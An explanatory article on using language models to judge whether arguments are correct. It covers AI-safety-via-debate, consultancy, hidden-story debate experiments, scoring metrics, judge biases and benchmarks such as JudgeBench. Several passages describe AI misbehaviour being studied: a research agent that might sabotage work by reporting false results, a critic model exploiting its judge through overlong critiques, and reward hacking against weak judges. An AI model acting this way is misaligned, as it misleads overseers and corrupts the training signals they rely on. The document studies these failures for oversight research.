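# Training language models to judge whether arguments are correct

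## What it means to judge an argument for correctness

Researchers already use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to grade summaries, essays and answers to questions. A harder task is to read an argument and decide whether its conclusion is correct. A model or person that does this is called a judge. The judge receives a question, one or two candidate answers, and a transcript of what the speakers said about those answers. It returns a verdict, which is the answer it takes to be correct, sometimes with a confidence such as 70%.

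A judge given two candidates picks one, and a judge given a single candidate accepts or rejects it. The single-candidate form suits code and logic puzzles, where one model can propose a solution and another can criticise it, as in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026).

Most of the direct evidence on such judges comes from debate, in which two debaters argue for opposing answers. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran three-round debates. In each round, both debaters wrote up to 150 words at the same time, having seen only the earlier rounds, and the judge read the whole record at the end. In other experiments, the debaters take turns. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used simultaneous speeches because earlier work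 had found that turn-taking can bias a judge towards whoever speaks second.

Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which one speaker argues for one answer unopposed and the judge may ask questions. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy because of a worry about reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use as part of tuning chatbots. In this method, people score a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards outputs that score well. If those people cannot tell true answers from false ones, the training favours answers that merely sound true. Consultancy represents the worst case by having the consultant defend the wrong answer exactly half the time. Michael and colleagues also doubled the consultant's length limit, so that a round of consultancy can contain as much text as a round of debate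 and the main difference is the missing opponent.

An off-the-shelf model can judge arguments with only instructions. To improve its judgments, a developer can add a few solved cases to the prompt, which is called few-shot prompting, or fine-tune the model by training it further on many such cases. Only fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Each solved case is a transcript with the correct verdict attached, so both methods usually need gold labels, which are answers already known to be correct. With either method, the model may also write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before giving its verdict.

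### Where the idea comes from

Developers train a model by rewarding good outputs, so somebody has to judge which outputs are good. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by how hard that judgement is. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as classifying an image. They cannot perform others, such as a robot's backflip, but can recognise when these go well. For the hardest tasks, people cannot even check the answer, because the flaw is too subtle to notice without help. The paper proposes having a second AI system point out the flaw, letting the first one reply, and asking a human to decide which of them gave the most true and useful information.

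"AI Safety via Debate" illustrates the judge's position with a question about where to go on holiday. One system says Alaska and the other says Bali. A judge who stopped there would choose Bali because it sounds warmer. The first system then objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. Each statement can reverse the verdict, so the judge is ready to rule only when neither side can add anything that would change it. Feeling certain is a poor sign that the debate has reached that point, since Bali may have seemed obviously right before anyone mentioned the passport.

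The scheme rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which Irving and colleagues call central and leave to experiment. They also give a theoretical reason to think that a weak judge could settle questions much harder than it could answer alone. The reason comes from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. They model the human judge as a fast algorithm H that reads a statement and outputs true or false. Without debaters, H answers a question q by computing H(q), which covers the class of problems called P. If one debater supplies a supporting statement x, the claim stands when H(q, x) is true for some x. This gives the class NP, the problems whose solutions are quick to check. If an opponent can reply with y, the condition becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), meaning that some opening statement survives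 every possible reply. If the number of turns can grow in step with the size of the question, debate with perfect play reaches a much larger class, PSPACE, which includes problems such as playing a turn-limited game of Go perfectly.

The judge itself has not become more capable. It still performs one quick check at the end, much as a novice can count the score of a finished game of Go between two masters. Irving and colleagues present the link to complexity theory as an analogy and do not expect trainable systems to reach all of PSPACE. The experiments with language models also change the judge's task. Khan and colleagues note that the original protocol requires the judge to rule on only one component of the argument, whereas their judge weighs a full transcript of free-form prose.

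In the same 2018 paper, Irving and colleagues suggest training a model to judge debates, because people cannot read every debate in a training run. The model would learn to predict the human's decision and would judge most debates itself. They expect it to need less ability than the debaters because they assume that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. But since the model is trained to predict the human's verdict, its training favors the correct answer only when the human gets it right.

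*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The system is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. The developer trains the agent through debates so that honest answers win. One assumption the safety case depends on is "good human input", meaning that the human judgements, or a model's simulation of them, reward correct answers reliably enough.

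The version that UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, posted online splits this assumption into two. The human judgements must have only a bounded systematic error relative to reality, and the simulated judge must have only a bounded systematic error relative to the humans. Random mistakes should average out during training, but systematic ones, such as a weakness for claims that play on emotion, would not. A model that copied human verdicts perfectly would meet the second condition but would also inherit any human biases that violate the first. UK AISI proposes to test the first condition with trial debates in fields such as mathematics, where human judgements can be checked against the right answer, but concedes that the result may not carry over to fields where this is not possible. It expects good human input to be among the hardest parts of the case to secure.

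### Truth, support and persuasion

"Correct" can describe an answer or an argument, and an incorrect argument can still reach a correct answer. For example, 17 × 24 = 408, and the natural way to calculate this is to split 24 into 20 and 4. A sound derivation finds that 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, then adds them to get 408. A lucky derivation miscalculates the products as 350 and 58. The first is ten too high and the second is ten too low, so the total is still 408. A failed derivation gets 340 right but miscalculates 17 × 4 as 78, and arrives at 418.

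| Derivation | Is the answer true? | Does the working support it? | Would it persuade a hurried reader? | Verdict that matches the gold label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound: 340 + 68 = 408 | Yes | Yes | Probably | Correct |
| Lucky: 350 + 58 = 408 | Yes | No, both products are wrong | Probably | Correct |
| Failed: 340 + 78 = 418 | No | No, one product is wrong | Probably | Incorrect |

A judge might track any of the middle columns: whether the answer is true, whether the argument supports it, or whether the argument persuades. The three derivations are about equally persuasive, because they share a layout and a confident tone, and the final addition is right in each. Only the sound derivation supports its answer, and the failed derivation is the only one whose answer is false.

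A gold label on the final answer rewards a judge for identifying whether the answer is true, so a judge that accepts the lucky derivation scores a point, and one that rejects it after noticing both slips loses one. The judge doesn't need to read the working at all. It could multiply 17 by 24 itself, or it could cast out nines, which means comparing remainders after division by nine. Both 17 × 24 and 408 leave 3, while 418 leaves 4, so this check gives the rewarded verdict on all three derivations. To reward a judge for finding the slips in the lucky derivation, a developer would need labels on the steps. Whether a judge trained only on answer labels learns to check steps is an empirical question.

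Putting the derivations into a debate can make the judge's task easier. If one debater defends 408 with the sound derivation and the other defends 418 with the failed one, they agree on 340 and differ only on whether 17 × 4 is 68 or 78, so the judge only has to check that product. But if the debater for 408 uses the lucky derivation instead, that debater has made two errors and the debater for 418 has made one. A judge that ruled for the side with fewer errors would choose 418, which is wrong according to the gold label. To reach the right verdict, the judge would have to correct the errors on both sides and work out the full product.

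In real arguments, too, how good the reasoning looks may not match whether the conclusion is true. UK AISI's sketch mentions true statements that nobody can defend well by deduction, because people or models know them only from long experience with many examples. It also describes false conclusions that rest on steps which each look fine. A debater can use one term in two senses in different parts of an argument, and a judge who sees only one part at a time will not catch the switch. Obfuscated arguments are a worse problem, because they contain a flaw that would take more computation to find than either debater has. In the classic form of debate, a debater who cannot identify the flaw in an opponent's case loses the point, so an honest debater may fail to win despite knowing that something is wrong.

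Researchers have studied the gap between persuasion and truth in debate. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) models debate as a formal game and examines when the most convincing answer is also the most accurate. The two coincide when anyone can easily tell who won, but may differ in other cases, such as when the judge can take in only a limited amount of information. Khan and colleagues measure persuasiveness and accuracy separately. A debater's win rate is the share of debates in which the judge picks that debater's answer. Unlike the judge's accuracy, it can be computed without knowing the correct answer. Experimenters can have each debater defend the right answer in one run and the wrong answer in another to see how much the debater's success depends on being right.

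How the judge uses a speech matters too. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* distinguishes a judge that verifies the claims in a critic's speech from one that summarises the speech as testimony. In the multiplication example, the verifying judge reads "17 × 4 is 68, not 78" and does the multiplication. The summarising judge records that the critic objected to the second product, and then has to decide whom to believe with little to go on except tone, detail and apparent expertise.

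### Predicting winners and rating quality

Much research on automatic judging has no true answer to score against, so its results are about persuasion or argument quality. Competitive debating is the clearest example. A motion such as a proposed ban is a matter of policy, and voters or a panel decide who wins.

*Debatrix* (Liang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) presents a system for judging debates of this kind. The system reads a debate one speech at a time, storing an analysis of each speech to use when it reads the next. It can analyze argument, sources and language separately and combine the results into one verdict. The researchers tested it on 100 debates from a website where users vote on the winner and 22 from university championships in which four teams compete. On the championship debates, the system named a winning team 51.5% of the time, compared with 34.9% for GPT-4 when it was given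 each debate all at once.

The system improves on GPT-4 but still performs poorly. In 16 of the 22 championship debates two teams won, and naming either counted as a success, so picking a team at random would succeed about 43% of the time. The opening opposition team was among the winners in 16 of the 22, so a judge that always named it would have scored 73%. On the website debates, the system did beat a constant guess. Its error score was 41.8, compared with 46.6 for GPT-4 and about 48 for calling every debate a tie. Even a perfect score on either set would show only that a model can predict the decisions of voters and panels.

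Related work asks models to rate arguments. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026) uses a scheme from argumentation theory with three dimensions. Logical quality concerns whether the premises are acceptable, relevant and sufficient for the conclusion. Rhetorical quality concerns whether the argument can win over its audience through credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, tone and arrangement. Dialectical quality concerns whether the argument helps to resolve a disagreement, for example by answering objections. Logical quality is close to support in the multiplication example, and rhetorical quality is close to persuasion. No dimension covers whether the conclusion is true. Under this scheme, the lucky derivation of 408 should score poorly on logical quality because two of its premises are false.

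Ocampo and colleagues gave 12 openly available models 13,952 pairs of arguments on 20 topics and had them pick the better one on each dimension or call a tie. The best model, a 70-billion-parameter Llama with a few solved examples in its prompt, matched the human label in about 53% of cases. Random answers matched in 36%, and always giving the same answer matched in about 47%. They also report a Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement meant to correct for chance, of 0.493. This figure should be read with caution because random guessing, which should score near zero, scores 0.286 in their results.

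The human labels came from crowdworkers, not specialists in argumentation. Only one crowdworker judged each pair, so there is no measure of how often two people would have agreed. This makes it hard to tell whether the 53% reflects weak models or noisy labels.

*Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 models as judges of 631 debate speeches. Fifteen people had rated each speech, scoring on a five-point scale how far they agreed that it was a good opening speech for its side. Some models agreed with an individual human rater as well as another human did. The stronger models ranked speeches much as people do but gave lower scores overall, especially to machine-written speeches. Strong judges still rated speeches by GPT-4.1 above those by expert human debaters. A speech can earn a high rating whether or not its side of the motion is right. A model that can write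 a first-rate opening speech for a ban can presumably write one against it too, so high ratings are, if anything, a reason for caution when judging which side is right.

### The hidden-story task

To check whether a judge's verdicts are true, researchers need questions that have known answers but that the judge can't answer without help. A judge that can multiply, for example, doesn't need a debate to work out 17 × 24. Much of the evidence on judges therefore comes from QuALITY, a reading test that researchers turned into a judging task by hiding the text from the judge.

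Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) built *QuALITY* to test whether models could understand long documents. It has 6,737 multiple-choice questions on articles and stories that average about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). Writers read the full text before composing questions with four options each. For each question, other annotators then had 40 seconds to skim or search the text and five more to choose an answer. If most of them got it wrong, but people with unlimited time agreed on an answer, the question went into a HARD subset, which holds about half the total. Since skimming usually isn't enough to answer these questions, a single well-chosen quotation is less likely to settle them.

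The gold labels also come from people. Each is the majority vote of the question's writer and the three or five annotators who read without a time limit, and Pang and colleagues dropped any question that most of those annotators found ambiguous or unanswerable. When they gave a sample of questions to new readers, the readers' majority answer matched the gold label on 93.5% of all the sampled questions and 89.1% of those in the HARD subset. So some of the hard questions still have wrong or disputed labels. Khan and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping only questions that every annotator with unlimited time had answered correctly, according to the gold label, and rated unambiguous.

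For the judging task, experimenters cut the four options to two: the correct answer and the wrong answer that annotators had rated the best distractor. They give the debaters the whole story and the judge none of it. Michael and colleagues used science-fiction stories from Project Gutenberg because a judge cannot use general knowledge to work out what happens in an invented world. In 91% of debates, their human judges gave each option a probability between 45% and 55% before reading any arguments. The safeguard is weaker for a model judge, whose training data may include the story. This is one reason experimenters also test a blind judge, which is given the question and the options but no arguments.

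If the judge has never seen the story under debate, either debater could make things up. A dishonest debater could invent a different plot in which the wrong answer is right, and the judge could not tell. Irving and colleagues anticipated this problem. In their version, debaters can reveal pieces of a large document or image to the judge, and whatever they reveal must be genuine. The QuALITY experiments meet this requirement with automatic quote checking. In Khan and colleagues' set-up, a debater marks a passage as a quotation and a program compares it with the story. The program labels exact matches as verified and everything else as unverified, and judges are told to trust only verified quotations.

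Michael and colleagues also limited how much debaters could quote. Each debater could write 750 characters per turn, of which up to 250 could be certified quotation, so on average a round revealed at most 1.8% of the story. Without a limit, the debaters could end up showing the judge the whole story, and the judge would then read it instead of weighing arguments about it.

Quote checking establishes that the quoted words are in the story, but not that they mean what the debater claims. A character's lie passes the check, and so does a sentence that the next paragraph contradicts. The judge still has to decide which debater's verified quotations better support their answer, and what an opponent's silence about a quotation might mean. This is the part of the work that interests researchers. It is closer to assessing support than anything the multiplication judge has to do, because the story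 judge cannot work out the answer independently. However, a judge can still score well by simpler means, such as siding with whichever debater has more verified quotations.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) also uses the hidden-story design, with debaters who must defend the right answer exactly half the time. UK AISI observes that most earlier debate experiments rely on the same dataset and on simple protocols. The design represents only one kind of advantage, in which the debaters know something the judge does not but may reason no better than the judge. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that future systems may instead reason better than their supervisors, and that some of what those systems know will not be in any document that a program can check. Mathematics and physics would need other forms of evidence, such as simulations or experimental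 data.

Some experiments leave out the hidden text for this reason. Carro and colleagues had a stronger model debate 100 pairs of true and false statements about science and technology, with weaker models and people without expertise in the subject as judges. Judges in that setting start with beliefs, some of them wrong. For example, someone who thinks that supersonic airliners never existed will lean towards the false account of American policy on them before the debate starts. The debates made the human judges more accurate, but most of the model judges did not improve comparably.

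## How a judge's verdicts are evaluated

Accuracy alone does not show whether a judge weighed the arguments well. A judge that rules correctly on three questions in four may have been able to answer some of them without the arguments, or may have favoured whichever answer came first or had the longer speech. To test for these possibilities, experimenters change the material given to the judge, or its order, and compare the scores.

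### Baselines and controls

A blind judge answers without reading any arguments, which gives a baseline for judges who do read them. On the hidden-story task in Khan and colleagues' experiments, the blind model judge was right 48% of the time, about chance with two options. Apparently it had not learned the answers in training and could not infer them from the wording of the questions. Blind human judges were right 60% of the time. An experimenter who assumed a 50% baseline for them would wrongly attribute ten points of their accuracy to the debate.

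A blind judge is a less useful baseline when the experiment hides nothing from the judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the judge sees a programming problem or a logic puzzle and one proposed solution, so the natural baseline is a judge that rules on the solution without reading any speeches about it. The experimenters also had each judge model solve the problems alone, to see how hard the tasks were for it. Success rates ranged from 12.5% for Gemini 3 Flash on the logic puzzles to 65.2% for Qwen3.5-35B on the code. A judge that can solve most of the problems can reach many correct verdicts without relying on the arguments.

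The ceiling is the accuracy of a judge that sees all the evidence. When Khan and colleagues gave a model judge the full story, it was right 92.5% of the time. Knowing this ceiling helps researchers avoid blaming the debate for questions the judge would get wrong anyway. Khan and colleagues did not run the same test on their human judges. They cite the 89% that Pang and colleagues measured for people who had the text for the HARD questions, and treat it as a lower bound because their own selection left out the disputed questions.

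Khan and colleagues also tested the judge with only the debaters' quotations and with only their arguments. It was least accurate with arguments alone, and much more accurate with quotations alone than with both together. On this task, then, much of the judge's improvement over the blind baseline comes from seeing passages of the story, and the debaters' arguments help the debater with the wrong answer more than the one with the right answer.

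Swapping the order of the answers guards against position bias, a judge's preference for the answer in a particular slot. If the right answer is in slot A more often than not, a judge that favors A will look better than it is. Khan and colleagues had the judge read each debate twice, the second time with the answers and their speeches swapped, and averaged the results. They kept letters and names out of the debaters' prompts so that a program could make the swap without rewriting any speeches.

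*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), a test in which the judge compares two responses to a question, uses a stricter rule. The judge earns the point only if it prefers the right response in both orders, or prefers it in one order and calls a tie in the other. Under averaging, a judge that always picks the first response scores 50%, as does one that picks at random in each order. Under the strict rule, they score 0% and 25% respectively.

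Tan and colleagues nevertheless compare their results with a random baseline of 50%, the score a judge would get by guessing once and keeping that guess after the responses were swapped. Some judges therefore look worse than they are. PandaLM, an early judge model fine-tuned to compare responses, scored 13%. This doesn't necessarily mean that it prefers wrong responses, because it may have changed its verdict with the order or called many ties.

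Word limits control for judges' preference for longer speeches. When Khan and colleagues had debaters revise their speeches in response to criticism, the revised speeches won more often but were also longer, so it was unclear whether the arguments had improved. The researchers then asked debaters for about 100 words and discarded speeches shorter than 70 words or longer than 150. Like Michael and colleagues, they gave consultants twice the limit, so the maximum was 900 words in either format.

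Experimenters also score judges on different questions from those used for tuning. Otherwise a prompt may score well because someone chose it for its results on the same questions, and a fine-tuned judge may have memorized the answers. Khan and colleagues rated the strength of their debaters on 291 questions and measured judge accuracy on 400 others.

With story data, splitting the training and test sets by question may not be enough. Khan and colleagues allowed up to five questions per story for model judges, and a judge fine-tuned on a transcript about one of them has learned part of the plot. They used each story only once with their human judges, who remember what they read. A trained model should likewise be tested on stories that don't appear in its training data.

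Debaters can also distort the measurement of a judge's accuracy. Models tuned to be honest often concede when they have to defend the wrong answer, and the judge then knows which side to pick. Khan and colleagues point out that if the debater on the wrong side always conceded, the judge would score 100% and the result would be useless. They gave both debaters the same instructions apart from the assigned answer, and chose between prompts by how often the debaters won, not by how accurate the judge became.

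### Turning verdicts into scores

Accuracy is the simplest measure:

accuracy = correct verdicts / all verdicts

It comes with sampling error, which depends on the number of questions. For a judge that is right about 75% of the time, the standard error is around 2 percentage points on 400 independent questions. On 47, the number that Khan and colleagues used for the final test of their human judges, it is around 6 points. (Several people judging the same question does not remove the part of this error that comes from the choice of questions.)

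The performance gap recovered places an accuracy between the baseline and the ceiling:

performance gap recovered = (accuracy with the method − baseline accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − baseline accuracy)

Khan and colleagues' model judge scored 48% blind, 75.6% after reading a debate and 92.5% with the full text. Debate recovered (75.6 − 48) / (92.5 − 48), or about 62%, of the gap between the blind and full-text scores. The paper reports about 60% on its set of 400 questions.

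The percentage of the gap recovered doesn't show how large the gap was. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to solve mathematics problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. The trained model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% when the judge read only its solution, at 74.7% when a critic argued against the solution, and at 77.3% when the reward came from the true answers. Debate recovered about 45% of the gap, which was a gain of 2 points of accuracy, while the 62% in Khan and colleagues' study was a gain of 28 points. Kenton and colleagues also measured the accuracy of the model that solves the problems, whereas Khan and colleagues measured the judge's accuracy.

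The result can also depend on how accurate judges would be if they had the text, which is uncertain. Khan and colleagues' human judges, who did not have the text, were 60% accurate without debate and 88% accurate with it. Debate therefore closed 97% of the gap if people with the text would score 89%, but only 70% if they would score 100%.

The judge isn't responsible for all of the unrecovered part either, because even an excellent judge will get some questions wrong if the decisive passage never appears in the transcript. Khan and colleagues examined the 12% of debates in which human judges ruled wrongly. In 67% of these, the debater with the right answer had chosen quotations poorly, and in 25% the judge had misread the debate or missed key evidence. A wrong verdict could have several causes.

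A further problem arises when the judge accepts or rejects a single answer. Suppose that 70 of 100 answers are right. A judge that accepts everything is 70% accurate, although it has learned nothing about any of them. To expose this, it helps to count four outcomes. True positives (TP) are right answers that the judge accepts, and false negatives (FN) are right answers that it rejects. True negatives (TN) are wrong answers that it rejects, and false positives (FP) are wrong answers that it accepts. The F1 score combines these counts separately for right and wrong answers, and macro-F1 is the plain average of the two:

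F1 for right answers = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1 for wrong answers = 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN)

macro-F1 = (F1 for right answers + F1 for wrong answers) / 2

For the judge that accepts everything, TP is 70, FP is 30, and the other two counts are zero. Its F1 is 140/170, or 0.82, for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, which gives a macro-F1 of 0.41.

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses the same four counts:

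MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The Matthews correlation coefficient runs from −1, when every verdict is wrong, to 1, when every verdict is right. A judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores about 0. If a judge gives the same verdict every time, the formula divides zero by zero, and the score is set to 0 by convention. The table compares three invented judges on the same 100 answers.

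| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 70 of 70 | 0 of 30 | 70% | 0.41 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 35 of 70 | 15 of 30 | 50% | 0.48 | 0 |
| Has some ability | 52 of 70 | 18 of 30 | 70% | 0.66 | 0.33 |

Macro-F1 and the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) distinguish a judge with some ability from one that accepts everything, even when accuracy does not. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports macro-F1 because the share of right answers differs between its tasks and because a one-sided defence of an answer tends to make judges accept it. Kenton and colleagues prefer MCC because it uses all four outcomes (correct and incorrect acceptances and rejections) and can detect when a judge has become too harsh or too lenient. They treat a falling MCC during training as the sign that the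 model is exploiting its judge.

MCC has the advantage that an uninformative judge always scores about 0. On macro-F1, uninformative judges can get different scores. In the table, the coin scores higher than the judge that accepts everything, although both are uninformative.

Both measures give equal weight to the two kinds of mistake, which may be wrong for a judge that supplies training rewards. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* points out that accepting a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. The two error rates are therefore worth examining separately for such a judge.

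When the judge also states a confidence, the Brier score measures how far its probabilities are from the truth:

Brier score = the average of (p − y)²

The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the probability the judge gives that an answer is right, and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. Always giving 50% yields 0.25. A judge that is right three times in four but always gives 98% confidence scores 0.24, almost as bad, because it is overconfident. With the same verdicts at 75% confidence, it would score 0.19. The score reflects accuracy as well as calibration, though it is sometimes described as a measure of calibration. A judge is calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives 75% confidence are right 75% of the time. When half the answers are right, a judge that always gives 50% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help distinguish right answers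 from wrong ones.

When a judge's confidence matches its accuracy, a developer can set aside the low-confidence verdicts. In Khan and colleagues' debates where judges did not question the debaters, human judges were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and they were right on 94% of those.

These formulas don't apply when the reference is a human rating of quality. For their debate speeches, Sternlicht and colleagues used weighted kappa, which measures how closely two raters' scores match, and Kendall's tau, which measures only how similarly they rank the speeches. Llama-3.1-8B had a higher kappa than the 70-billion-parameter version but a lower tau. Sternlicht and colleagues explain that models tend to get a higher kappa when their scores are spread similarly to the human scores, even if they rank the speeches less well.

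### Biases of model judges

Khan and colleagues found four biases in their model judges, which were from 2023. One was a preference for longer arguments, which they measured by telling debaters to write 100, 200 or 300 words. When GPT-4-Turbo judged, debaters with higher word counts won more often, and Khan and colleagues note that it favoured longer arguments even when they were worse.

Position bias was strongest in GPT-3.5-Turbo. GPT-4-Turbo's was about the same as that of the human judges, except that blind humans were more affected by the order. A verdict might flip after a swap because the judge is unsure, and GPT-4-Turbo was less confident, on average, when its verdict flipped. In 25% of cases, though, it was still more than 98% confident. The researchers also tried GPT-4-Base, a version without the later tuning for chat, hoping its probabilities would better reflect its uncertainty,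 but it always chose A.

One study measured overconfidence by comparing the probabilities GPT-4-Turbo gave to "A" and "B" as the next word of its verdict. The probabilities were too extreme in every format, while human judges reading the same debates were underconfident. Setting aside doubtful verdicts also worked less well for the model than for the humans. In consultancy, the model's accuracy was modest even on the verdicts it was most confident in.

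The last bias is trust in unverified quotes, which judges sometimes accepted despite their instructions. Khan and colleagues tested this on 150 questions by relabelling verified quotes as unverified for one side at a time, leaving the arguments unchanged. With the original prompt, the judge's accuracy hardly changed, so it was ignoring the labels. With a prompt that explained the verification system more forcefully, accuracy was high when the wrong side's quotes were relabelled and low when the right side's were. Since only the labels differed, the judge was now relying heavily on them.

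The evidence on newer models is uneven, but length still affects verdicts, at least for small models. Kenton and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a model from 2025, as their judge. In preliminary runs they put no word limit on the critic, the model that argues against each solution. Its critiques grew much longer during training, and it soon won on almost every problem, including those where the solution was right. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle flaw.

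Judges also still show position bias. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 models compare 50,013 pairs of responses, both overall and on 87 attributes such as clarity and correctness. They ran every attribute comparison with the responses in both orders, and left two judges out of the main analysis because their position bias was so severe. For the rest, they counted a comparison only if the judge chose the same response both times. This removes much of the bias but also the close calls, so the resulting agreement figures are probably inflated.

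Khan and colleagues' evidence on overconfidence and unverified quotes is about GPT-4-Turbo. Finding out whether newer judges share these faults would require repeating the tests.

A judge can also lean towards accepting or rejecting in general. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tests current models on classifying responses as accurate or inaccurate. It reports each model's accuracy and its leniency, the share of its errors in which it judged an inaccurate response accurate. Accuracy was high at default settings, at 97.1% for GPT-5.5, 96.2% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93.9% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. But most of these models' errors were lenient, with shares of 72% for GPT-5.5, 82% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 97% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. GPT-5.6 Terra leaned slightly towards rejecting, with a leniency of 44%.

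The errors are also concentrated. On one difficult part of the benchmark, Gemini 3.7 Flash was right only 34% of the time and GPT-5.5 63%. The best of these models on that part was gpt-oss 120b, an older model with open weights, at 83%. A model can therefore average above 90% and still judge poorly in the cases where a developer would most want help. Most of Gemini's errors went in one direction, so taking a majority of its repeated verdicts would be unlikely to remove them.

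### Benchmarks that test for correctness

Debate experiments measure a judge and its debaters together, but some benchmarks test the judge alone by giving it a fixed set of texts. JudgeBench is the best known of these for testing whether a judge can identify correct responses. Tan and colleagues built it because earlier tests scored judges by their agreement with crowdworkers, who may favour the more plausible or longer response when a question is hard. They argue that a judge should check first whether a response follows the instructions, then whether it is correct, and only then its style.

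To make the pairs, the researchers took difficult questions with known answers from existing datasets and had GPT-4o answer each one several times. They kept the questions it answered correctly on some attempts and wrongly on others, and paired a correct response with an incorrect one. Because one model wrote both responses, they differ little in style, and a judge can't succeed by preferring its own kind of prose. The researchers also discarded responses that the automatic checker had marked wrong only because of formatting, since those would have given judges an easy cue. Of the resulting 350 pairs, 154 test knowledge, 98 reasoning, 56 mathematics and 42 coding.

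Under the strict rule, GPT-4o scored 50.9% when it only named the better response and 56.6% when prompted to write its own answer before comparing the two responses. With the second prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3%, DeepSeek-R1 73.1%, and o3-mini 80.9% at its highest reasoning effort. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, both from early 2025, reason at length before responding, and o3-mini gained ten points between its low and high settings. Much stronger models have appeared since, so 81% should not be taken as the current limit.

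A high score on JudgeBench may show only that a judge can solve the questions itself, like a judge that checks 17 times 24 by doing the multiplication. Tan and colleagues had four of the models solve the questions directly, and each solved about as many as it judged correctly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, solved 64.6% and judged 64.3% correctly. If the prompt tells a judge to work out its own answer first, the judge can then compare final answers and ignore the reasoning that led to them.

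Solving and judging accuracy no longer match within individual subjects. On mathematics, GPT-4o judged 75.0% of pairs correctly and solved 58.9% of the questions, so seeing two worked solutions seems to have helped. On coding, all four models did better at solving than at judging, so a model that can write a correct program evidently can't always recognise one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 88.1% of the coding problems but picked the working program in only 64.3% of pairs. Both subjects have few pairs, and solving and judging are scored slightly differently, but noise is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

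The model that writes the pairs also affects the scores. When Tan and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark with responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that model's own score as a judge fell from 64.3% to 44.8%. A drop is expected because the construction method selects questions that the writing model answers unreliably.

*RankJudge* (2026), a newer benchmark of multi-turn conversations, shows the opposite pattern. GPT-5.5 generated and verified its pairs of conversations. Judges receive Elo ratings, the scale used in chess. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 1959 and GPT-5.5 second with 1867, a lead that on the standard scale corresponds to winning about 63% of head-to-head contests. When the researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 generate the pairs instead, GPT-5.5 fell from second place to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third, while the other 19 judges kept almost the same order. A model may more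 easily identify the better conversation when it created the difference deliberately than when the difference is an error it made and could not detect. In either case, researchers should not rank a judge on pairs that the same model wrote.

*RankJudge* also records how much the judges wrote. Many middling judges used 7,000 to 10,000 tokens per comparison, while Gemini 3.1 Pro needed about 1,700. Reasoning for longer may help a given model, as it did for o3-mini, but the length of reasoning is a poor guide to which models are better judges.

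Judges can score well on pairs labeled for correctness without assessing correctness. In the pairs that Cao and colleagues drew from RM-Bench, one of their 17 sources, the responses differed so clearly in style that a simple weighted sum of a judge's attribute ratings could predict the labels almost perfectly for several judges. RewardBench, another popular test, includes pairs of correct and incorrect mathematical solutions and pairs of working and faulty programs. By the time JudgeBench appeared, the best model scored up to 97% on these pairs. Tan and colleagues suspect contamination, because developers commonly train reward models on the dataset that supplied the mathematical solutions.

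Cao and colleagues' attribute ratings also suggest that correctness is the difficult part of judging, because judges agree about it less than about other qualities of a text. When two judges disagreed about which response was better overall, they still agreed on 91.5% of comparisons of harmfulness, but on only 66.0% of comparisons of final-answer correctness and 64.2% of comparisons of factual accuracy. Random guessing would produce 50% agreement.

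Benchmarks that give one label to the whole response cannot show whether a judge has found the flaw. ProcessBench has the judge locate the first wrong step in a written mathematical solution. In the lucky derivation of 17 × 24, which reaches 408 by adding 350 and 58, the judge would have to point to the step that produced 350. Guessing is much less effective here than in a pairwise test, because a ten-step solution that may contain no error has eleven possible answers instead of two.

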